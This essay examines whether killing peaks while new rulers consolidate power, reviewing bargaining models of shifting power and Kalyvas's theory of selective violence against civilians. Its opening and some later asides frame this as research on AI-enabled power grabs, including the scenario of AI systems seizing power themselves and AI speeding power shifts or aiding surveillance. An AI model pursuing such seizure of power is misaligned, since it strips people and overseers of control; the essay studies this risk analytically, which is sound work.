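# Violence during the consolidation of power, and what it implies for AI-enabled power grabs

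## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A power transition is a change in who can compel obedience, whether inside one state or between states. Coups, revolutions, foreign conquests and elected leaders who abolish elections all cause one. Almost nobody dies in some transitions, while others begin years of executions and massacres.

One explanation for the difference is timing. For a while after a new government takes office, other people (army officers, party bosses, rebels, a hostile neighbour) could still throw it out. The claim is that violence is worst during this period and falls once nobody can remove the rulers. This also matters for AI, because some researchers fear that a small group could use advanced AI to take power, or that AI systems could take it themselves. If the pattern is real and carries over to those cases, the worst killing would come after the takeover had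 apparently succeeded.

Whether the pattern is real depends a good deal on where one draws the lines between phases.

### Dating the phases

Seizure is the phase in which a group takes the main levers of power, such as the army command and the ministries. In a coup it often lasts hours or days. In the consolidation phase that follows, the new rulers govern but rivals could still remove them. Secure control begins when no rival has a realistic chance of removing them. Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, describe the middle phase as a "critical period" because dictators come to power with the support of elites who can also remove them. They write that dictators who get through this period are more likely to last.

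The end of seizure is the easier boundary to date. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit that this threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but it separates failed seizures from very short consolidations. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 kept him out of power for only three days, so theirs was a failed seizure. The definition excludes sitting leaders who grab extra powers, rebels who fight their way in, and foreign armies such as the Tanzanian one that drove out Idi Amin in 1979. These can also be power transitions, but researchers must date the end of seizure case by case, perhaps at the fall of the capital.

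The end of consolidation is much harder to date because no announcement marks the point at which a ruler becomes secure. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write that "No dictator is inherently secure in office," so secure control has to mean a low risk of removal, not zero risk. A ruler's eventual fate is a poor guide to when that risk was low, since someone who ruled for thirty years may have been in danger during some of them, and someone who fell in year fifteen may have been quite safe in year ten.

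A better marker of when consolidation ends is who commands armed people. Van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, a study of mass killing and rivalry inside authoritarian regimes, counts someone as an elite rival only if that person has armed followers, such as a senior officer, a defence minister, the head of the secret police or a governor with troops. An ordinary civilian minister does not qualify, because a coup attempt needs armed support. By this marker, consolidation ends roughly when no one in such a post, no rebel army and no foreign state could act against the leader. Researchers will still disagree about the date by one or several years, so a finding deserves trust only if it holds when the date is shifted by that much.

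Rulers have consolidated power only if they are also safe from every rival at once, including their own generals. By van der Maat's count, roughly 40 percent of episodes of mass violence struck people in territory that the government firmly held, including Cambodia under Pol Pot and Rwanda in 1994. But the leaders in both countries were in a dangerous struggle with one another, so they were still consolidating power even though they controlled the territory.

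### Keeping the deaths out of the dates

The claim becomes true by definition if historians use the violence itself to decide when consolidation took place. For example, a historian might see that a regime killed thousands of people in its eighth year, infer that the rulers must have felt threatened, and so count that year as part of consolidation. If enough cases are classified this way, violence will peak in consolidation whatever actually happened.

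Political scientists have made this mistake even with good data and careful statistics. *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008) re-examined a published finding that regimes in the middle of the Polity index, a scale running from dictatorship to democracy, suffer the most civil war. Some components of the index included a category for factional competition that was "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and could extend to civil war itself. Without those components, the relationship disappeared. *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research* (Hill 2013) found a milder case in research on state abuses. Democracies do abuse their citizens less, and the result is very robust, but it holds partly because the concepts of democracy and state abuse overlap. For example, a state that jails people for forming a party becomes less democratic and more abusive through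 the same act. Van der Maat suspects a similar problem with ideology, and asks whether some communist leaders really were less radical or whether scholars rate them that way because they killed fewer people.

The remedy is to measure the rivals' chances directly. Gleditsch and Ruggeri (2010), in *Political Opportunity Structures, Democracy, and Civil War*, complain that studies of civil war have almost always used democracy scores as a proxy for challengers' opportunities instead.

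A simple check for circularity is to remove every killing and arrest from a regime's record and ask a second researcher to date the phases from what remains. The original dates are independent of the violence if the second researcher puts the boundaries between phases in the same places, and depend on it if the boundaries move.

Existing measures would only partly pass this check. Van der Maat measures rivalry at the top of a regime in two ways. One counts successful, failed, alleged and rumoured coups. Powell and Thyne exclude rumours, partly because governments invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. That is a serious concern here, because a secure ruler who made up a conspiracy before a round of arrests would appear in the data as insecure. Van der Maat's other measure estimates the probability of a coup attempt from the leader's time in office, whether the leader is new, and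 whether the regime is purging its lower ranks. This suits a study of mass killing, but such purges are often themselves repression, so anyone testing whether repression peaks during consolidation would have to drop them from the estimate.

A ruler who has been safe for ten years may lose a war and become vulnerable to rivals again. It seems right to call this a return to consolidation, but doing so lets a defender of the claim explain away any late massacre by saying that the ruler must have lost control. Mao Zedong is hard to classify for this reason. Van der Maat dates the start of Mao's episodes of mass violence to 1949, 1958 and 1966, and his purges of powerful rivals to 1954, 1959, 1966 and 1971. Whether the later dates count for or against the claim depends on whether anyone could have removed Mao in those years, and the evidence for that has to come from something other than the purges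 and killings themselves.

### What to count

Repression is a government's use of killing, torture, imprisonment or threats against people under its rule. Selective violence targets individuals for their suspected actions, while indiscriminate violence targets people for where they live or which group they belong to. A purge is a leader's removal of members of the ruling group, by dismissal, exile, prison or death. Not every sacking is a purge, because dictators also move people around for mundane reasons (Baturo and Olar, 2026, *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*).

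Deaths are the obvious measure of violence. In *Concepts*, the opening chapter of a book on violence in civil war, Kalyvas (2006) relies on homicide because it is unambiguous and easier to measure reliably than other harms. Kalyvas also insists on separating violence from conflict, since places in the same war can differ enormously in how many civilians die. In takeovers, too, how strong a challenge the new rulers face is a separate question from how many people they kill.

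However, a fall in deaths under secure control may mean that the rulers have become milder, or only that people are too afraid of being killed to resist. As Kalyvas writes, "successful terror implies low levels of violence". Figures on imprisonment and torture help to distinguish the two, but they won't reveal repression that works through threats alone.

Legal executions are another gap in the data. Hill points out that researchers generally judge abuses by international standards but leave out executions that domestic law allows. Secure rulers write the domestic law, so if they switch from extrajudicial killings to court-ordered executions, some of the deaths will drop out of the statistics and the claim will seem better supported than it is.

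Deaths from hunger are even harder to handle. Kalyvas counts only violent and intentional harm, which excludes deaths from famine and disease. That makes sense for battlefields, but governments can also starve people through policy, and van der Maat notes that Pol Pot singled out a rival's region for the seizure of rice. It is safer to report such deaths separately and check whether adding them changes which phase looks worst.

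### Four meanings of "most dangerous"

Even when people agree on the dates and counts, they can mean different things when they call consolidation the most dangerous phase. They may mean that more people die per month, that more people die in total, that the rulers are most likely to lose control again, or that harm is most likely to become permanent.

An invented example shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose a regime kills 1,000 people a month during six months of consolidation, then 50 a month during twenty years of secure control. The monthly rate is twenty times higher during consolidation, but secure control lasts forty times as long, so it accounts for 12,000 deaths compared with 6,000 during consolidation. In general, more people die in the less violent phase whenever the ratio of the two phases' lengths is greater than the ratio of their monthly death rates.

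A low average can also include a short period of intense killing. Suppose all 12,000 of the later deaths fell in a single year and the other nineteen years were peaceful. The average for secure control would still be 50 a month, but during that year people would have died at the same rate as in consolidation. A test of the claim should therefore compare the worst months of each phase as well as the averages.

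The chance that the rulers lose control, by contrast, is higher during consolidation than under secure control because of how the two are defined above. No evidence could show otherwise, so this is not an empirical finding. It matters anyway, because in the months when the rulers are vulnerable, their opponents can still undo what has happened.

Control can become permanent without any deaths. Lock-in, a state of control that nobody can reverse from inside or outside, might arrive in the month when the last general able to refuse an order retires. That month could have the fewest deaths of the year and still be the worst in the view of someone who cares mainly about the long run.

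### Evidence for and against

The most testable version of the claim is that more people die per month during consolidation than during the seizure of power before it or the secure control after it. After a coup, even a few deaths can push the rate above that of the seizure, since Powell and Thyne report that most coup attempts are bloodless. The seizure's rate is much harder to exceed when a movement wins power in a civil war, because the seizure is itself a war.

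A fair test would cover every takeover of a given kind, including the many that are forgotten because little happened afterwards. It would also compare the same rulers before and after they secured control. Rulers who fall during consolidation never reach secure control, so comparing insecure rulers with secure ones partly compares those who lost power with those who kept it.

The strongest test would compare how quickly killing declines under rulers who take different lengths of time to become secure. If security reduces killing, rulers who become safe in six months should stop much sooner than those who need six years. If deaths fall at the same speed in both groups, the cause is probably something else that comes with time in office, such as having fewer targets left.

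The claim fails if deaths per month hold steady or rise once independent evidence shows that the rivals are gone. This might happen for at least two reasons. First, *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book built on a database of repressive spells from 1976 to 2006, argues that repression rarely changes unless something disturbs the ruling group. Becoming secure hardly disturbs it, so the repression might continue. Second, some rulers want to remake society by force. Mass killing provokes resistance and can invite invasion, so a ruler who plans it and wants to survive has good reason to become secure beforehand. Van der Maat puts the puzzle as "Why not consolidate power first?" If mass killings cluster in the years after rulers become secure, that favours ideology as the explanation and counts against the claim.

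A few cases could also account for most of the deaths. Van der Maat lists only twelve episodes of mass violence outside guerrilla war since 1945, and attributes between eight and eleven million deaths to them. An analysis that weights every takeover equally might support the claim while one that weights every death equally refutes it. It seems wise to run both analyses, separately for selective and indiscriminate violence.

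Researchers have proposed three reasons why violence might peak during consolidation. First, when power is shifting fast, the side that is losing ground may prefer to fight while it still can. Governments face this danger when they decide how quickly to disarm an armed opposition, the choice Robert Powell (2013) studies in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*. Second, new rulers often know little about who their enemies are, which is why Curtice and Arnon, in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, expect reprisals to last longer after failed coups. Third, the winners distrust one another because, as Svolik argues in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictator can take power from allies, who can threaten a coup in return.

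## Why a fast shift in power makes fighting rational

When a new government fights the people who could still remove it, soldiers die, factories close and lenders leave, so the fighting destroys part of what both sides want to control. If both sides have a rough idea of how the fight would end, they should be able to agree on that outcome in advance and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, describes this as the central puzzle about war in general, because wars keep happening despite the damage they do.

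The sides may fight because they misjudge each other. A government that doesn't know how strong a militia is may offer it too little, because a generous offer lowers the risk of fighting but wastes money if the militia would have settled for less. Dal Bó and Powell (2009), in *A Model of Spoils Politics*, study a related problem in weak states, where the government usually knows more than the opposition about how much there is to share. The opposition can't easily tell whether a small offer means the government is poor or stingy.

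But misjudgement doesn't explain long wars well. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength and tactics quite well. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) therefore asks why two sides that know everything relevant about each other might still fight.

Powell argues that rivals who can't share a prize, such as the post of commander-in-chief, could still toss a coin for it instead of fighting. If they are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.4 of it from fighting and 0.5 from the coin toss, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser would still have armed followers, and neither rival can commit beforehand to accepting a loss.

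A commitment problem arises when a peaceful deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. New governments are prone to this problem because they tend to gain strength after they take office.

### Deriving the condition

Suppose side 1 is a new government that is getting stronger, and side 2 is a militia that is still armed but getting relatively weaker. In each round they divide a pie of size one, which might be a year's tax revenue. They can agree on how to split this round's pie, but they can't make binding promises about later ones. Either side can fight instead. The winner then keeps all the pies from that round on, minus the part the war destroys, and the loser gets nothing.

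The symbols are as follows:

- t is the current round and t+1 is the next one.
- δ is the value today of a pie that arrives next round. At δ = 0.95, waiting a round costs 5 percent of the value.
- B is the value today of this pie and all later ones, 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
- p is the government's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the pies that a war destroys.
- M1(t) is what the government can expect if it fights in round t, which is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). M2(t) is the same for the militia, (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

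To avoid a war this round, the government has to offer the militia at least M2(t), since the militia could get that much by fighting. The most it can hand over at once is the whole of this round's pie, which is 1. It can also promise a share of later pies, but only up to a point. From next round on it could get M1(t+1) by fighting, so the militia won't believe any promise that would leave the government with less. That leaves at most B − M1(t+1) for the militia, and because this arrives a round later, it is worth δ[B − M1(t+1)] today. The militia therefore prefers war if

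M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

This round's pie plus the discounted value of the later ones is the value of all the pies, so 1 + δB is just B. The right-hand side becomes B − δM1(t+1). Moving the terms around and subtracting M1(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side measures how much the government's power grows in one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what remains to share after each party gets what it could have won by fighting. War follows when one round's shift in power is larger than the surplus. Powell (2004) had already proved that such a shift is enough to cause fighting in a broad class of bargaining games.

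The government would also like to avoid this war, and would give up some of its future gains to do so. But it cannot convince the militia that it will still hand over those gains once it is strong.

### A worked example

Suppose a war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), δ is 0.95, and the government's chance of winning this round is 0.3. All the pies together are worth 20. If they fight now, the government can expect 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 and the militia 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. These add up to 16, so the surplus is 4, the amount the war would destroy.

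Now suppose the government's chance will jump to 0.8 next round, perhaps because an army corps is about to join it. The government could then expect 12.8 from fighting. The shift is 0.95 × 12.8 − 4.8 = 7.36, well above 4, so the militia attacks now. The militia expects 11.2 from war, and the best offer it could have believed was worth 7.84, which is this round's pie plus 0.95 × (20 − 12.8).

If the same change comes in ten steps of 0.05, the largest one-round shift is 0.52, far below 4, so peace is possible. For example, the militia could take the whole pie in each of the ten rounds and 36 percent of every pie after that. At the start, this deal is worth about 12.3 to the militia, more than it expects from war. The government would also accept the deal, because it can wait ten rounds for its share while it gets stronger.

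However, a slow shift doesn't guarantee peace. In those ten steps the militia got generous terms, as it would if it were the side making the offers. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell works through a version in which the rising side makes every offer and the declining side can only accept or fight. The rising side then gives just enough each round to put off the war until the next round. With the numbers above, the militia can expect 11.2 pies from fighting now. If it waits one round while the government's chance of winning rises to 0.35, it can expect 10.4, worth 9.88 today. It would need the difference, 1.32 pies, to agree to wait, and the government has only one pie to give. So even the ten-step path would end in war, although a path of twenty smaller steps would not.

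| How the government's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | Largest one-round shift (surplus: 4) | First payment if the government makes every offer (available: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 7.36 | 8.16 |
| Ten steps of 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Twenty steps of 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

When the rising side makes the offers, peace depends on how much it can pay immediately, so foreign aid or loans would help and a recession would hurt. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, which the survey uses as an example, a government of the poor would like to buy off a rich elite. In a bad year even a tax rate of zero may not be enough, because the elite knows that taxes will go up again once the economy recovers and a coup is harder to stage, so it stages the coup during the recession. Besides tax cuts, real rulers can offer higher public-sector wages and subsidies, according to Paine, who studies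 when autocrats share power. But all of these are easy to withdraw later.

### How large the shift has to be

If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the one-round rise in the government's chance of winning. The left side is what the militia gains by fighting now rather than after the shift, and the right side is what the war costs. If a war destroys a fifth of the prize, the government's chance must jump by more than 0.25. If it destroys a tenth, a jump of about 0.11 is enough. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

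A smaller shift in power is therefore enough to cause a fight when fighting would bring smaller losses. Most coup attempts are bloodless, so rivals inside a regime may be tempted to attempt one over shifts far too small to start a civil war. AI could make fights more likely by making power shift faster or by reducing the losses involved in seizing it.

Surprise can have the same effect as a shift in power. Suppose the government wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does. A side that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so loses 2f of its own chance of winning. Powell shows that bargaining is sure to break down among patient players when

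2f(1 − d) > d.

If d is 0.2 and the two sides are evenly matched, this happens once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 0.625. That threshold seems quite low for a coup or a palace arrest, where much of the advantage comes from moving before the other side is ready.

Sometimes the concession itself changes the balance of power, as when a government asks a militia to hand over its weapons. Powell reports a result from an unpublished paper by Fearon: if small concessions cause only small changes in strength, the two sides never fight, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The stronger side takes a little at a time and always leaves the other just indifferent between giving in and fighting. War becomes a danger when a concession can't be made small, such as the surrender of a mountain pass. When a war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, Powell finds that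 a single concession makes war certain only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 in the example.

It is uncertain whether shifts this large happen in practice. Powell acknowledges in his survey that the condition is hard to meet, and that a side that is falling behind can often make up some of the loss by spending more on weapons. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties make their policies harder to reverse when they expect to lose power soon. For instance, Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they thought their control was temporary. But one election can change control of a legislature only because everyone accepts that a bare majority rules. It is less clear what would shift power so suddenly in a country with weak institutions.

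The evidence from civil wars is thinner. Fearon and David Laitin examined thirty randomly selected civil wars and found that the fighting often ended when foreign support for one side changed. Most of those changes didn't seem to result from events in the war. This suggests that large shifts in power can come from outside, but it is little evidence of how often the fear of a shift starts a war. Powell calls it an open question how much the mechanism matters in practice.

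Large jumps in power do seem more plausible just after a takeover. A ruler who replaces the commander of the capital's garrison may gain control of the whole garrison in a day. The length of a round also depends on how often the rival can act. A general who expects to be in command for years has many chances to strike and can wait, but one who has orders to leave for an embassy on Monday may have only one chance.

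### Consolidating with and without a fight

*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) applies the argument to state consolidation. In its model, factions fight while power is shifting quickly and make deals while it is stable or shifting slowly. If the shift speeds up again, fighting resumes. A government that consolidates slowly enough can do so without any fighting.

In this model, fighting also holds back the shift in power, unlike in the simple example above, where one war settles everything. The National Science Foundation (2009), in its summary of the research grant behind this work, explains that fighting often delays consolidation, and that the faction in government cannot commit to not exploiting the stronger position it will have afterwards. An opposition may therefore keep fighting for years without much hope of winning, because the war keeps the government from becoming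 too strong. Powell adds that fighting now rather than later can reduce the total losses from fighting.

If this is right, the claim that consolidation is the most violent phase needs refining. Rulers can be insecure for a long time without much violence, as long as nobody expects the balance of power to change quickly. The dangerous months would be those in which the rulers are about to become much safer. Slow consolidation also wouldn't be obviously better than fast consolidation, because it makes fighting less likely but leaves the rulers and their rivals in a dangerous relationship for longer.

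The 2012 model doesn't explain why a government would choose a dangerous pace. In *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, Powell makes the pace the government's choice. In each round, the government decides how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate power. The opposition can either accept the offer and let the consolidation go ahead, or fight to disrupt it.

Coercive power is roughly a government's ability to weaken the opposition by lowering what the opposition could get from fighting. A government that has it always tries to disarm its opponents in the end. How it does so depends on what Powell calls contingent spoils, the extra benefits that begin only once the government has a monopoly on violence and people feel safe enough to invest and trade. If these are small, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as an armed force as fast as it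 can without provoking a war. If they are large, it tries to defeat the opposition militarily.

A larger reward for peace leads to war, probably because buying people off takes time and the spoils don't begin until it is finished. Suppose the spoils would be worth half a pie per round and peaceful disarmament takes ten rounds. At δ = 0.95, the spoils are worth 10 if they begin now and about 6 if they begin ten rounds later. The delay reduces their value by about 4, as much as the war in the earlier example would destroy. The comparison is rough because the government might lose the war, but it shows how a government could become too impatient to buy its opponents off.

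Real governments often do some of both. Driscoll (2009) describes states that use force to split a rebel movement and then bring selected remnants into the government, and argues that most states since 1945 have dealt with armed uprisings in their peripheries this way. Such cases are hard to classify as "peaceful" or "violent" consolidations, because the killing comes first and the payments afterwards, and the militias that join the government may have settled mainly because they saw what happened to the others.

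The rulers could promise to stop before they become too strong, but something has to hold them to that promise. Meng and colleagues argue that a deal only truly shares power if the ruler would lose by breaking it. Courts or parliaments can sometimes impose that loss, but not when they are weak, as they often are in new regimes. The opposition then has to enforce the deal by being able to fight.

Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models when the threat of a fight can restrain a ruler. The ruler occasionally gets a chance to grab more power, up to a physical limit that depends on things like geography, logistics and military technology. The opposition also gets chances to fight, but they become rarer as the ruler becomes stronger. If the limit is in a middle range, the ruler may stop short of it, because going further would lead the opposition to fight. If the limit is extremely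 high or extremely low, the ruler can't credibly promise any restraint.

Even in the middle range, mutual suspicion can cause a war unless the limit is fairly low. The opposition fights because it expects a power grab, and the ruler grabs power because the opposition is going to fight anyway. So the same two sides, with the same weapons, could either share power or go to war, depending on what each expects the other to do.

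### Which side does the killing

In the basic model, the declining side attacks. After a takeover, this is usually the armed opposition, so the model explains counter-coups well, along with revolts by militias that are about to lose their weapons. But the new rulers, who are usually the rising side, do most of the killing after a takeover. They gain from waiting, and in the basic model they would rather pay their rivals than fight them.

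Separating starting a fight from killing people in it closes part of this gap. A militia may attack because it is losing power, be defeated, and then suffer most of the deaths. The basic model would explain why the fighting began, but not how many prisoners the government shot afterwards.

New rulers may also strike first because they expect a coup. This first-strike problem applies to a rising side as much as to a declining one. New rulers also aren't always rising. Officers who have just seized a capital by surprise may be at their strongest on the first day, before units loyal to the old government regroup. The basic model then predicts that the officers will attack while they can. To test this, researchers would have to use troop numbers or unit movements to establish who was gaining strength, rather than infer it from who attacked.

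Powell's 2006 article describes another motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may prefer to eliminate the threat permanently. Suppose a government has the whole pie but must spend part of it each year on guards and garrisons. If it would win a war with probability 0.9 and the war would destroy a fifth of the pie, its expected share from fighting is 72 percent, so it does better to attack if security costs more than 28 percent. This motive could persist after a ruler has secured control, since that control may depend on very expensive guards.

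In the 2013 model, the rising side has a reason to fight during consolidation itself. A government that expects large gains from a monopoly on violence may choose to defeat its opponents because buying them off would take too long. Of Powell's work, this model probably best fits the claim that violence peaks before rulers are secure. It also suggests why the fighting would stop after consolidation, when the government has no armed opposition left to defeat.

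A government can defeat an armed group without killing its members. It can lower what its opponents would get from fighting by taking their weapons, locking up their leaders or sending them abroad. Some rulers do this, while others kill thousands of people who have already surrendered. Killing prisoners could be the only way to make the victory permanent, since they might escape and rearm, but showing this would require evidence about how often defeated rivals come back, which the models don't supply. Both the basic model and Luo's are built on the assumption that the loser of a war never gets anything again, so neither can explain why a ruler would choose killing over exile.

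The models also leave out unarmed civilians, who are most of the people who die. The two players are a government and an opposition that can fight, and each can bargain because it has weapons. A farmer in a village that both sides want to control has no army and can't start a war, so neither side needs to offer the farmer anything to prevent one.

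## Why partial control leads to the killing of civilians

Unarmed civilians matter to armies because of what they know. A farmer may know where the rebels sleep, who feeds them and which road the next patrol will take. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, uses the value of this information to explain why armed groups kill civilians in irregular wars, which are civil wars with no front line in which at least one side hides among the population.

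An army in such a war can rarely tell its enemies from bystanders. The CIA estimated that less than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. Each side therefore tries to stop civilians from defecting, Kalyvas's term for helping the other side. Killing people at random doesn't achieve this, because someone who stays loyal is then as likely to die as someone who defects. Each side has to convince people that it punishes defectors in particular, and to do that it needs the defectors' names.

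An armed group can look for the names of people helping its enemy in captured documents, or get them through torture or from paid informers. But the most common source is denunciation, in which civilians volunteer accusations against people they know. Many of these accusations are false, because people use them to settle private quarrels. Killing the accused still deters others from helping the enemy. People give such help in secret, so the neighbours can't tell whether a victim was guilty, and many assume the victim was. According to a British intelligence report of 1921, all but one of the people the IRA had killed as informers had told the British nothing, yet the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective.

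### When it is safe to denounce

People keep quiet mainly because they fear revenge. If a villager denounces a neighbour to the government, the neighbour's family can denounce the villager to the rebels. Anonymity offers little protection in a small community. In one Greek village, the Germans brought a hooded informer to point out members of the resistance, but so many villagers recognised the informer that the hood had to be removed.

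Kalyvas models the choice as a game between two villagers who support opposite sides. Let x be what one villager gains if the other dies, y what the villager would lose by dying, and q the chance that the victim's family gets its revenge. Denouncing pays if

x > qy.

In Kalyvas's illustration, where x is 33 and y is 100, a villager denounces if the chance of revenge is below about a third. That chance falls as the villager's own side gains control of the village, because the other side can no longer reach the people who informed on its supporters. If the two sides are equally strong, neither can protect its informers, so both villagers stay silent for fear of revenge.

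### Five levels of control

Kalyvas sorts places into five zones according to how firmly the government or the rebels hold them.

Where the government has full control, its troops and officials can move safely day and night. Helping the rebels there is close to suicidal, so almost nobody does it. Villagers could denounce one another without fear, but officials know that there are hardly any defectors and that most accusations must be false. Once people see that officials ignore their accusations, they stop making them. The government may still imprison people, but it will probably kill few.

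Where the government is dominant but the rebels still get in occasionally, some villagers help the rebels and others feel safe enough to report those who do. The government then has a reason to kill and the names of people to target, so selective killing should be most common here.

Where control is evenly split, many people help one side or both. Both sides most want to kill defectors here, but nobody dares to identify them. Either side could kill without knowing who defected, but the survivors could easily go over to the enemy, who is just as close. Kalyvas therefore expects such villages to be "oases of peace" for civilians, although they lie at the centre of the war. The same reasoning applies in reverse where the rebels are stronger.

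| Who controls the village | Who gets help from defectors | Who gets usable denunciations | Predicted killing of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Almost nobody | Nobody | Little; if any, indiscriminate and by rebels |
| Government, mostly | Rebels | Government | Selective, by the government |
| Both equally | Both sides | Nobody | Little |
| Rebels, mostly | Government | Rebels | Selective, by rebels |
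| Rebels, fully | Almost nobody | Nobody | Little; if any, indiscriminate and by the government |

This seems to contradict Powell's point about first strikes, which suggests that violence should be worst where both sides feel most vulnerable. The two arguments could both be right if soldiers attack each other mostly where they are evenly matched, while civilians are killed mostly where one side has the upper hand.

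### How well the zones predict killings

Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, using the civil war that began under German occupation in 1943. The study covered about seventy villages in an ethnically homogeneous area, so ethnic hatred couldn't account for the differences between them (Kalyvas, *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*). Kalyvas used interviews, court archives and secondary sources to reconstruct the war in every village, and calls the results "broadly supportive" of the theory (*Empirics II*, 2012). The book that contains the study, *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), reports that selective killings were significantly more likely in villages that one side largely but not totally controlled than in villages under full control.

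Some villages had fewer killings than the theory predicted, perhaps because people who had once spared each other felt bound to do so again. Others had more, which Kalyvas attributes to revenge. In Almopia, an ethnically divided region in the north, violence was considerably less widespread than in the Argolid, and the ethnic divide seemed to have little effect.

In the Greek test, one researcher reconstructed both the killings and the levels of control, largely from the same interviews and archives, so knowing that a village had suffered many killings could have influenced the judgement of who controlled it. The Vietnam War offers a better check, because the American military rated control hamlet by hamlet for its own purposes. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used these ratings and found that the Viet Cong's selective violence was much more common in hamlets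 they mostly controlled than in any of the other four zones.

Tests by other researchers support the theory less well. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi studied Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 1987 to 2005. When they pooled both sides' violence, selective violence was more frequent and more intense in areas of dominant but incomplete control, as the theory predicts. When they separated the two sides, Palestinian violence still fitted the theory but Israeli violence didn't. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where Israel was dominant. The pooled result probably overstates the support for the theory, because an Israeli killing in an area largely under Palestinian control also counts as a killing under dominant but incomplete control, even though the weaker side in that area did it.

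Kalyvas's (2012) review of this research, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, discusses two similar cases. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries managed to kill selectively in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled. They got most of their information from guerrillas who had changed sides, not from residents. In Vietnam, Rex Douglass found that the government aimed its selective violence disproportionately at contested and partly rebel-held areas, where residents should have been too frightened to talk. The government may instead have got names through interrogations and threats of collective punishment.

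In all three places, the side that broke the pattern could get names without relying on neighbours to feel safe enough to inform, and AI surveillance could be another way to do this. In the review, Kalyvas accepts that researchers can drop several of the theory's original assumptions, including that information comes mainly from local denunciations, that groups kill civilians only to deter defection, and that the rival sides behave alike. Dropping them makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a strong army that kills where the theory doesn't predict it no longer counts clearly against the theory.

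The evidence from Sierra Leone is mixed. An earlier study by Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein found no link between territorial control and violence against civilians. *Rebel Violence Against Civilians in Sierra Leone* (Grieco 2016), a master's thesis, argues that they measured control too coarsely, by counting each side's troops in a whole chiefdom. Grieco instead divided the war into nine periods of fairly stable control and worked out who held each village in each period. The rebels did use selective violence, but only very close to their bases, possibly because fighters have to spend time near a village before they learn anything about the people in it. The rebels also kept up their indiscriminate attacks, though they had reason to stop if such attacks drove people to the enemy.

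### When forces kill indiscriminately

A group that can't identify individual opponents may turn to indiscriminate violence instead. Kalyvas expects this mainly in places the enemy holds, where information is scarcest. In Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling were heaviest in hamlets under full Viet Cong control.

Indiscriminate violence is easy to carry out, but it often backfires. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2004) argues that it is counterproductive under quite common conditions. If obeying the army doesn't keep people alive, they have good reason to join whoever can protect them. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found that bombing civilians shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong, a result that held under several statistical methods.

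Forces often learn over time to kill less indiscriminately. The German army in Greece told its junior officers to stop ordering reprisals on their own authority, although it never fully enforced the rule. Its killings became more selective once it had Greek auxiliaries who knew the villages. The United States later ran the Phoenix program, which targeted individual members of the Viet Cong's organisation and aimed to kill them, jail them or scare them into defecting.

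The main exception is a war in which one side is far stronger. If the weaker side can't protect anybody, people gain nothing by joining it, so the stronger side can kill indiscriminately without losing much support. New rulers with weak rivals might be in the stronger side's position, so their killing could become less selective as they become safer.

### Why a group might choose partial control

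Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, reproduce the main pattern with a simpler game. A civilian can leak information to the enemy for a reward r, on a scale where dying is a loss of 1. If the civilian tries, the group that holds the territory learns of the attempt and detains suspects. The probability that it has caught the right people is α, which for simplicity also represents its degree of control. The group then kills the suspects or lets them go. It loses s if the information leaks, and a further c if it kills innocent people.

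A civilian who expects the group to kill will still defect if (1 − α)r is at least α. The group prefers killing to letting everyone go if (1 − α)(s + c) is less than s. Rearranging these, killings happen only when

c/(s + c) < α ≤ r/(1 + r).

The group doesn't kill below this range of control, because it would be too likely to kill the wrong people, or above it, because nobody defects. The range exists only if c is smaller than s times r, so a group that would lose a lot by killing innocent people never kills.

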